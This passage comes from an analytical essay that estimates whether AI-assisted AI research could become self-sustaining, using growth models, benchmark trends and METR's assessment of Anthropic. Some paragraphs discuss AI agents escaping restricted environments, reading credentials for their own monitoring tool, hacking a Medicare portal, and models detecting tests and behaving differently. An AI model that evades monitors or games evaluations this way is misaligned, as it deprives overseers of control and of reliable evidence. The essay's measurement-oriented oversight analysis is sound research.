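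These pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. If a capability doubles every four months, a complete stop of 11 days forgoes about 6 per cent of growth, and one of two weeks about 8 per cent. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some work continued and researchers could spend the time planning.

A single pause delays progress without lowering the loop gain, just as a temporary budget cut does. Pauses would weaken the loop only if they became longer or more frequent as models improved. The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to about 7 per cent of a year. If efficiency tripled over the next year and pauses rose to 14 per cent of the time because more capable models caused more incidents, working time would fall by about 8 per cent. Relative to the tripling of efficiency, that fall would subtract about 0.07 from the total elasticity, taking it from 0.68 to 0.61 in the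 running example. A brake of that strength would prevent a runaway only if the total elasticity was already very close to one.

Permanent safeguards work in the same way. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored models, according to Profile. On a fixed stock of chips, those models would have 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the compute they had before. If monitoring always takes the same proportion of compute, research is slower but the gain is unchanged.

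The loop gain falls if oversight takes more work as models improve, which can happen when people have to review more AI-written research. If the extra oversight uses up a quarter of the research effort that a more capable model adds, u in the running example falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the loop gain from 0.6 to 0.45. AI assistance then multiplies the steady rate of progress by 1.8 instead of 2.5. A laboratory could measure part of this effect by recording how much compute and staff time it uses for oversight with each new model.

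### The cost of a late response

Growth continues while people investigate, negotiate and draft rules. Something that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during a six-month response. The table compares this with unauthorised footholds that double every three weeks.

| Time before the response takes effect | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes three weeks |
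|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack | 1.07 times | 1.5 times |
| 88 days, as with the Medicare portal | 1.7 times | 18 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | About 400 times |

A company can safely take two weeks to make a decision about its own research, but a spreading population of agents would grow by more than half in that time. Six months is far too long to take to respond to such a population.

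For authorised research, a slow response means that people design safeguards for one generation of models and apply them to the next. If a limit has to take effect at a given level of capability and takes six months to arrange, people have to start arranging it when capability is at about 35 per cent of that level. Starting so early is politically hard because most people will not yet see the danger.

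Legislation can take longer still. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about threefold between the Medicare breach in June 2026 and the start of 2027, and 24-fold by the end of that year. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months up to 2025. If the doubling time were exactly eight months, capability would grow 1.7-fold during a six-month delay, compared with 2.8-fold if it were four months.

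### Which brakes have a measurable strength

Organisations can measure detection time by planting harmless imitations of unauthorised activity at random times, without warning the people on duty, and recording how long each one lasts before someone removes it.

The analysis has to include the cases that nobody finds. Suppose a company plants 20 cases and stops the exercise after 14 days. Staff remove 16 after an average of three days and miss the other four. The 20 cases are active for a total of 16 × 3 + 4 × 14 = 104 days. If the daily chance of removal is constant, mean survival is 104/16 = 6.5 days. At 0.2 new footholds a day, the reproduction number is 1.3, so the population grows. Averaging only the removed cases would give a survival time of three days and a reproduction number of 0.6, which would wrongly imply that the population shrinks.

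A company with fast detection needs few trials. At 0.2 new footholds a day, the threshold is a mean survival of five days. If the true mean is two days, about five removals are enough to put the estimate two standard errors below the threshold. If it is four days, the company needs about 80.

OpenAI's exercise during its September pause was a step in this direction. Its agents found ways out of their restricted environments, but the company says it found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim would be much more useful if OpenAI published the detection times, because outsiders could then compare exercises. Response times also need testing, because on 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the delay came from the decision not to stop.

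No exercise can measure detection against a more capable agent that adapts to the monitoring. A skilled person can stand in for one, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, but a future model may find methods that no person would think of. It may also recognise the exercise and wait for it to end, which would make detection look better than it is. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, but a few times models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

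Agents may also be able to affect monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But defenders will have better AI too, and Hugging Face used AI agents to help detect the July attack. Forecasters therefore have to assume which side will gain more from each new model, because whether detection keeps up depends on it.

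Political will is just as hard to measure, although there is reason to expect incidents to strengthen it. The Medicare breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and an urgent review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and more than 100 organisations joined an alliance to develop security standards for agents. UK AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Each of these could shorten the next response by helping people recognise an incident sooner and know whom to contact.

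Competition, however, discourages developers from slowing down. OpenAI said that its controls in July came "at the cost of research velocity", and a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. UK AISI cites estimates from 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If only the closed developers paused for six months, open models might catch up. A developer that expects this has a strong reason to keep its pauses short. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days were too short to erase a lead of that size, so they provide little evidence of what it would do if making its models safe took six months.

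## Combining the estimates and separating the measured from the assumed

With estimates for all three factors, calculating the gain of the research loop takes one line of arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, so each additional ECI point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort for the gain to exceed one. The generous estimate is about 9 per cent, or 0.087, which gives:

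1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

On these numbers, the feedback isn't strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration a very loose first draft.

### What the 15 per cent threshold demands

Epoch AI finds that frontier models have been gaining about 15 ECI points a year. Increases of 15 per cent per point compound, so better models alone would have to multiply research effort about tenfold every year, in addition to any growth from hiring people and buying chips. The annual multiple is 3.7 at 9 per cent per point and 1.9 at 4 per cent, the slope for a twofold uplift.

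Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, uplift would have had to rise from one to almost 12 to meet the threshold. In the generous estimate, it rises only to four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a true fourfold uplift is very unlikely, since Anthropic would have to gain as much from AI as from having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, in meetings as well as in coding. Anthropic's surveys don't establish the size of the uplift either. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an internal survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

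METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

A twofold uplift gives a loop gain of 0.28 if all research speeds up. If only labour speeds up, and labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, the gain is 0.09 for a twofold uplift and 0.19 for a fourfold one. The figure of 0.56 is therefore generous both in assuming a fourfold uplift and in applying it to all research.

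Anthropic staff have since reported much larger effects. In informal polls in October 2026, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold uplift would meet the threshold if it came from a 16-point increase in ECI, but the new model is presumably further ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet than Opus 4.8 is. If the lead were 25 points, the gain would be 0.65.

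The recent doubling, from sixfold to twelvefold, implies a slope above 15 per cent if the new model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate into an equal speedup for the company.

### One published number reverses the answer

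The table combines the two estimates of uplift with three values for the return to research. The three values correspond to algorithmic efficiency growing 2.5-fold, threefold and tenfold a year while research effort triples.

| Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add for a gain of one | Gain with a twofold uplift | Gain with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent | 0.23 | 0.45 |
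| 1 | 15 per cent | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 2.1 | 7 per cent | 0.59 | 1.2 |

The loop gain is below one in five of the six combinations. The exception uses the fourfold uplift and the tenfold growth rate. Replacing the threefold rate with the tenfold one more than doubles the gain, so an analyst can reverse the conclusion without collecting new data.

But changing one input often requires changing the others. In the earlier example of a hundredfold rise in AI inference, research effort grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which lowers the return from 2.1 to 1.5 and the gain from 1.2 to 0.86. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the uplift is fourfold, the gain is below one whenever effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year.

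A large uplift also implies that research effort grew quickly, which lowers the estimated return. At 15 ECI points a year, the fourfold estimate implies that better AI multiplies research effort by 3.7 each year. If additional people and chips also triple effort, total effort grows 11-fold a year. Tenfold growth in efficiency then gives a return of only 0.96 and a loop gain of 0.54. This correction is valid only if the efficiency and uplift figures cover the same years, and they overlap only in part. Even so, the combination of estimates that puts the loop gain above one probably counts some of the same progress twice, once as a high return and once as a large uplift.

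The tenfold rate also conflicts with the capability slope of 6.5. Each year, capability should rise by 6.5 times the combined log growth of efficiency and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Taking 4.5 and a threefold rise in efficiency gives:

6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 6.5 × (1.10 + 1.50) = 16.9 points a year

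This is reasonably close to the 15 that Epoch AI finds. With tenfold growth, efficiency alone would account for all 15 points, and the extra compute would have contributed nothing. Keeping both the tenfold rate and the growth in compute means lowering the slope to about 3.9, which reduces the gain from 1.2 to about 0.7.

Other errors push two factors in the same direction. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024. Suppose its annual growth factor has been 1.5 times what analysts think. Then some of the progress they credit to algorithms came from compute, and an estimated threefold gain in efficiency was really twofold. This lowers the return from 1 to 0.63. The estimated slope of capability against compute would also be too steep, because the newest models would have used more compute than the data show. Treating the two errors as independent would therefore understate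 the uncertainty in the gain.

The gain could still be above one. If the slope has recently jumped to 17.5 per cent, as in one of the earlier examples, the gain is 1.14 even with a return of only one. Cunningham and colleagues say their model can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What a gain of 0.56 would still do

The steady-state formula, 1/(1 − gain), gives a growth-rate multiplier of about 2.3 for a gain of 0.56 and about 1.4 for a gain of 0.28. The multiplier also applies to growth in capability, because growth in training compute both raises capability directly and feeds the loop.

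A multiplier of that size is large compared with recent forecasts. In an August 2025 exercise cited by Cunningham and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. In a steady state, a tripling caused entirely by the loop needs a gain of 0.67, which is well below the runaway threshold.

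The best outside evidence on the actual speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

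These numbers give a rough check on the loop gain. AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9 in growth. Without AI, growth would have been 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or 1.6. If growth were already in a steady state, that would imply a gain of 0.38. METR thinks the true speedup could be between 1.3 and 3, which gives gains of 0.18 to 0.53 if AI's share stays at 80 per cent.

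The steady state is a poor assumption, though, because the multiplier takes years to build up. Suppose a gain of 0.56 suddenly appears in a laboratory whose efficiency and outside research effort have been tripling every year while its training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If e is 0.6 and s is 0.4, which makes the return one, capability growth is about 1.5 times its old rate after a year and 1.8 times after 20 months. A speedup of 1.6 could therefore come from a gain well above 0.38.

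The estimate of 0.38 could also be too high. The 80 per cent covers everything AI did for Anthropic's research, including the effect of running far more AI, but the loop gain should include only the effect of better models. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, but this doesn't cover the chips that run experiments and AI researchers.

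The estimated speedup also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The estimate has also risen with each new set of models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) lists estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

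Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't recalculate the 80 per cent figure. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out a hiring spree, new data or a single research breakthrough as the explanation for the acceleration, because none of them could have sustained it for so long.

Anthropic uses a different threshold for concern, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a steady state, a doubling caused by AI needs a gain of only 0.5, so a laboratory can reach that point while its loop is still well below the threshold for a runaway. In a filing before its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk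 Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The evidence for each link

The table covers the research loop, the loops through money and machinery, and the spread of unauthorised agents. "Measured" means that someone has estimated the quantity from data, however roughly. "Measurable" means that a workable method exists but nobody has published an adequate result. "Assumed" means that the quantity depends on future systems or decisions that nobody can yet observe.

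The entry for inference efficiency refers to the amount of AI work a laboratory gets from a given stock of chips, which can improve separately from training. Better models can write faster inference software, which lets the laboratory run more AI researchers to improve training. Another entry refers to an experiment in which METR tested whether one model could detect that another was secretly pursuing a second task. METR (2026) shows in its February progress report that accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the model it monitored.

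| Link | Best evidence | Design | Main bias | Study that would improve it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to tenfold a year | Comparison of models over time | Uncertain training compute after 2024 | Disclosure of compute for recent models | Measured |
| Growth of research effort | About threefold a year | Counts of staff and chips | Leaves out AI inference and data | Complete accounts of research inputs | Measurable |
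| Response of research effort to capability | 4 to 9 per cent per ECI point | Self-reported uplift at two dates | People overestimate their gains | Random assignment of teams to model generations | Measurable |
| Substitution between labour and compute | Elasticity of 2.58 or −0.10 | Regression on four companies' spending | Guesswork about research compute | Teams with a tenth of their usual compute | Measurable |
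| Response of capability to training compute | 6.5 ECI points per log unit | Comparison across models | Larger models also tend to be newer | One recipe trained at many sizes | Measured |
| Response of capability to algorithms at fixed compute | Same 6.5, by assumption | Small experiments that suggest less | Extrapolation from tiny models | Old and new methods compared at several scales | Measurable |
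| Feedback through inference efficiency | Agents' gains level off at a few thousand dollars | NanoGPT speedrun | One narrow task | Teams with different inference budgets | Measurable |
| Response of revenue to capability | 0.09 for the industry, 0.21 for Anthropic | Ratio of growth rates | Includes the effect of extra chips and new products | Customer response to unexpectedly good or bad models | Measurable |
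| Response of world output to capability | About 0.0005 | Survey of executives' forecasts | Executives may misjudge AI | Company records of AI use and output | Measurable |
| Growth of computing capacity | 3.3-fold a year | Count of chips | Combines higher spending with cheaper chips | Chip deliveries and prices as orders rise | Measured |
| Return to hardware research | 5 to 7 | Past falls in the cost of computing | Decades of shrinking transistors | Returns for newer kinds of improvement | Measured |
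| Future limits on power and construction | Delays and cancelled projects | Company reports and news counts | Some projects move elsewhere | Public record of grid connections and delays | Assumed |
| Machines that build machines | None from a complete system | Simulation | Leaves out mines and chip plants | Audit of what people still make for an automated factory | Assumed |
| New footholds per agent per day | Over 60 per cent success on component tasks | Tests of separate steps | No count of real attempts | Complete sequence in a sealed network | Measurable |
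| Survival of a foothold | Days to weeks | Expert judgement and three incidents | Undetected cases are missing | Planted cases at random times | Measurable |
| Detection of more capable agents | Accuracy varies with the monitor's relative strength | Tests with current models | Future agents may adapt | The same test on every new model | Assumed |
| Strength of the human response | Pauses of 11 days and two weeks | Case histories | Few cases, all of them short | Drills that include the decision to stop | Assumed |

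All four measured entries describe growth in inputs, or what followed from it, and largely come from years when people did nearly all the research. None of the links in which AI itself acts on research, earns money or escapes control has been measured, though some may be measurable.

A single revenue growth rate can be misleading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of the year, but doubts that this can last because the company can't get enough compute. Dividing that rate by the growth in capability would give an enormous estimate of how strongly revenue responded to capability in that quarter, but the estimate would be little help in predicting the next.

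### Which measurements could move the verdict

We can rank the links by changing one estimate at a time and recalculating the gain. The other values stay at a return of 1, a slope of 9 per cent and a capability response of 6.5. The revenue row uses the wider condition, in which income buys more chips.

| Link | Range of estimates | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
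| Response of research effort to capability | 0.9 to 17.5 per cent per point | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Return to research | 0.4 to 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Response of income to capability | 0.0005 to 0.086 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Response of capability to better algorithms | 0 to 6.5 | 0 | 0.56 |

The response of research effort is the first priority for better measurement. Its estimates differ by a factor of about 20, and it is probably changing with every generation of models. A trial that assigned teams to different models would narrow the range more than any other study. The easiest improvement would be for a laboratory to disclose how much of its research spending goes to running AI, which would allow an estimate that doesn't rely on self-reports.

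The return to research has a similar effect on the result, although its highest values are hard to reconcile with the other inputs. Better data on this return would mostly be growth rates for efficiency and effort from the same laboratory over the same years.

Income matters only if the stock of chips is allowed to grow. The high-end estimate uses the industry's revenue and gives research compute a weight of two-thirds in research effort. Customers' spending on training compute then adds 0.56, and their spending on research compute adds 0.37. Even if only half of the apparent response is real, the total is 1.03. With the twofold uplift, the same halved response gives 0.75. These totals leave out the extra data that income could buy, which would raise them. They also assume that suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising prices, and that AI's share of world spending can keep growing.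 A research gain of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that the company or the industry as a whole is below the threshold.

The calculation already assumes that capability responds to better algorithms as much as it does to compute, so a better measurement of that response could only lower the result. It could overturn a claim that the loop gain is above one, but it couldn't raise an estimate of 0.56 above one. Much the same is true of the substitution between labour and compute.

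The estimate of 0.56 leaves out the loop through inference efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push a system over the threshold when the main loop falls short. To do so here, it would have to supply the missing 0.44. In the long run, 1 per cent more AI inference raises training efficiency by a percentage equal to the return to research multiplied by inference's share of research spending. If the return is 1 and the share is 5 per cent, each ECI point would have to make inference almost four times as efficient, which is not credible. If the share is half, a gain of about 14 per cent per point would be enough. This is another reason to measure the inference share, although the NanoGPT results suggest that extra inference soon stops producing discoveries.

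For unauthorised agents, better data on how long they survive would help most, because the current estimate of days to weeks means the reproduction number could be above or below one.

### What laboratories have been asked to publish

Cunningham and colleagues say the three largest gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories; how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and inference; and AI's direct contribution, such as its share of technical advances. They published their full list of requests in September 2026, and some of the information has since appeared, mostly from Anthropic.

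| Request | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released after 2024 | METR examined Anthropic's figures, but the public can't |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | METR saw staffing data at Anthropic |
| Spending on experiments and inference, by field and over time | No systematic reporting |
| AI's share of technical advances | Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, which is only a rough substitute |
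| Total research spending, with a suitable price index | Anthropic has disclosed total costs, which include serving customers |
| Revenue over time | Anthropic has published it in its prospectus |
| Response of the cost of raising money to capability | Researchers could estimate it once a laboratory's shares trade |

The list also includes studies that a laboratory would have to carry out, such as a randomised trial of more capable models, tests of AI agents on real training problems, and measurements of efficiency at several scales. It covers the compute used in later stages of training and spending on data too.

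In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that neither frontier laboratories nor leading hardware companies systematically report how much research they have automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

The information companies publish can also lag behind what they know. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

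Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a serious objection to publishing research methods, but a much weaker one to publishing budget shares. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from knowing whether inference takes 10 or 50 per cent of Anthropic's research spending, while outsiders could use the figure to narrow the most uncertain factor in the loop gain. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace of progress.

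## How long a gain above one would last and how it would show in the data

A gain above one can be temporary because the elasticities change as research advances. Every estimate so far describes AI research at a single moment. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, which would make progress come in spurts.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

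Suppose training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up. AI can improve the algorithm for one of them but not the other. If A₁ is the efficiency of the unassisted process and A₂ that of the assisted one, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the assisted process initially accounts for 90 per cent of the total cost. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 19, and another tenfold gain cuts it only to 10.9. However good the AI becomes, the unassisted work still costs 10, so overall efficiency can't rise more than tenfold.

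The acceleration stops long before that ceiling. A 1 per cent improvement in the assisted algorithm raises overall efficiency by only w per cent, where w is that process's current share of the cost, and w shrinks as the algorithm improves. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues' condition works out as:

s + (e × u × c) × w − (1 − w) > 1

The last term on the left is the penalty for the shrinking share. The table uses invented values of 0.2 for s and 1.5 for e × u × c, which make the loop much stronger than in the earlier running example.

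| Assisted process's share of the cost | Overall efficiency, compared with the start | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1 | 1.45 |
| 80 per cent | 2 | 1.20 |
| 72 per cent | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 0.45 |

This loop's gain starts well above one and falls to one once efficiency has risen 2.8-fold. Another spurt could follow if AI learned to improve the other process too.

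Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a kernel, the low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip, runs at 50 per cent efficiency, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. Without that record, a large speed-up in one kind of work is a poor guide to how long the overall acceleration will last.

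How long a spurt lasts also depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought thinks ten years of progress could fit into one only if software can still improve more than ten-billion-fold (ten orders of magnitude) and returns stay favourable until it gets close to its limits. It puts the chance of such a year at about 20 per cent.

Loops with a gain above one have lasted a long time before. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the example of human population. More people came up with more ideas for improving farming, and better farming fed more people. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. Growth has slowed since, largely because people chose to have smaller families, even though farming kept improving. A loop's gain can fall below one because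 one link weakens, even while research continues to succeed.

### Narrow skill and broad skill

Faster algorithmic progress may also have little effect outside AI research, as in the earlier example where algorithmic progress sped up while growth in broad capability slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in narrow skills than in broad ones in the near term, mainly in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while improving slowly at work where success is harder to define.

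They do not see a growing gap in the data yet. Capability, measured by the ECI, has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms affect capability the same way as extra compute, their effect isn't weakening. But the ECI is poor at detecting this gap because it comes from benchmarks. METR warns that Anthropic's version measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae.

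OpenAI's records of its own research offer evidence of a gap between benchmark results and real research work. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that OpenAI's models completed only 86 per cent of tasks without human help even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80 per cent success rate, their limit was tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours at the same success rate, and Naam extrapolates to about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times OpenAI's figure. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. If much of the gap is real, AI research needs some of the broad skill that benchmarks miss, and a narrow acceleration would stall without it.

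But narrow progress could also improve AI at a wide range of work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that optimizes only for benchmark scores and discovers an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev models a gain that rises and then falls. He sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current research approach at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. As capability x rises, a growing share of AI's potential contribution gets through testing and training to the next system, starting at half and approaching all of it. Meanwhile research hardens at a rate of 2/(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. The reproduction number is therefore:

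R = potential gain × share that gets through × (1 − x)/2

R rises at first because the share is rising, then falls because the room for improvement is shrinking. It peaks at a capability of about 0.2. The scenarios differ only in the potential gain.

| Scenario | Potential gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
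| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Even the smooth scenario, which never comes near the threshold, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the weak scenario, R exceeds one for about five years, as capability rises from 0.11 to 0.30, and falls back below one well before AGI. The lead from those years lasts because hardening slows later progress but doesn't undo earlier gains.

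Someone living through the weak scenario would probably not notice the gain crossing one. Solving Burtsev's equation without its half-year delay gives a growth rate that rises by less than 2 per cent over the whole episode. Without feedback, the growth rate would have fallen by about half by the time capability reached the same level, so the loop mainly prevents a slowdown.

The timing of AGI changes only gradually as peak R crosses one. Lowering the potential gain from 3 to 2.8 keeps R below one throughout, with a peak of 0.99, and delays AGI by only about half a year.

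These parameters are illustrative. Burtsev took the 24 years to AGI from expert surveys, and says that no direct measurements constrain the potential gain, the hardening or how quickly the share rises. The model also treats the limit of the research approach as fixed. A new kind of AI model could raise that limit and start another spurt, so the long-run pattern might be several spurts with slower periods between them.

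### Large speed-ups below the threshold

A feedback loop with a gain below one can still produce a year of very fast progress. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In that calculation, a feedback strength of 0.7, where 1 is the threshold, yields 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any additional compute.

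The result depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research at the start. For example, suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, that it accounted for half of all AI progress and more compute for the rest, and that e is 0.5. At a gain of 0.7, the growth rate then falls by about 14 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

| Speed-up in software progress on the first day | Years of total progress in the first year | Speed-up in software progress after a year |
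|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 3.0 times |
| 18 times | 3.5 | 3.4 times |
| 30 times | 4.4 | 3.7 times |

On these assumptions, making 3.5 years of progress in one year requires software progress to suddenly become about 18 times as fast. That is a strong assumption, because automation will probably arrive gradually. By the time AI takes over the last research tasks, earlier models will already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements, so the final jump will be smaller. The calculation also ignores any limit on how far software can improve. Even so, a tenfold jump gives 2.6 years of progress in one year, and the speed-up fades over that year instead of running away.

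Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates a longer-lasting effect by assuming that compute keeps growing. Besides the usual multiplier of 1/(1 − gain), automation makes the research workforce grow faster, because more compute can run more AI researchers and larger training runs make each one more productive. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of total progress, the total becomes about 2.1 times as fast. The speed-up lasts as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate, but it would fade if investors or chip suppliers couldn't sustain that growth.

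### What capability trends can reveal

Epoch AI's index shows rapid and fairly steady progress. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate was about 12 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the second, but two intervals between chosen models are too few to establish an acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

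A straight line on the index means exponential growth, and outside inputs can explain a lot of it. On the earlier figures, growth in training compute alone adds almost 10 points a year, and staff and experiments account for part of the rest, so we can't tell from the line whether the loop gain is 0.2, 0.9 or just above one. The line is better evidence against a gain far above one, which would have bent it sharply upwards unless the gain appeared only recently.

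Exponential growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, is largely the same trend as linear growth in ECI, so the horizon adds less evidence than it seems to. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If ECI rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. *METR Time Horizons* puts the horizon's growth at tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate. However, the faster rate covers models from 2024 and 2025 and could also come from heavier spending.

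Estimates of the horizon have also become too imprecise to reveal a change of pace. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon near 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the current rate. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks stop giving reliable results at that point.

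METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that progress has sped up, but its result depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. According to Infobae, METR cautions that growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. Lorica adds that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

In May 2026, Todd suggested that the apparent acceleration might reflect a single data point, Mythos, and an unusually large increase in its training compute. thezvi grants that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress is a defensible reading of the public models, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the faster trend. METR's conclusion about training compute also counts against Todd's explanation.

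Even if an acceleration is real, the gain may be below one. The earlier example, with a gain of 0.56, reaches a speed-up within METR's range in under two years. One year of faster growth therefore can't show whether a speed-up will level off or continue.

### Naam's argument and the replies

Naam accepts that AI does much more of the research than it used to, but argues that this hasn't produced a runaway. Anthropic's figures show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks, although none autonomously. OpenAI's results in July were about the same as its average for the first seven months of 2026. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also sees diminishing returns to research and no sign that AI progress has sped up. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it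 is now to sustain itself, which implies a current gain of 0.1 to 0.2.

METR's November assessment is evidence against Naam's September claim about the rate, but it doesn't clearly refute his estimate of the loop gain. A gain of 0.2 multiplies steady growth by 1.25, which is below METR's central estimate of AI's effect but close to its low end.

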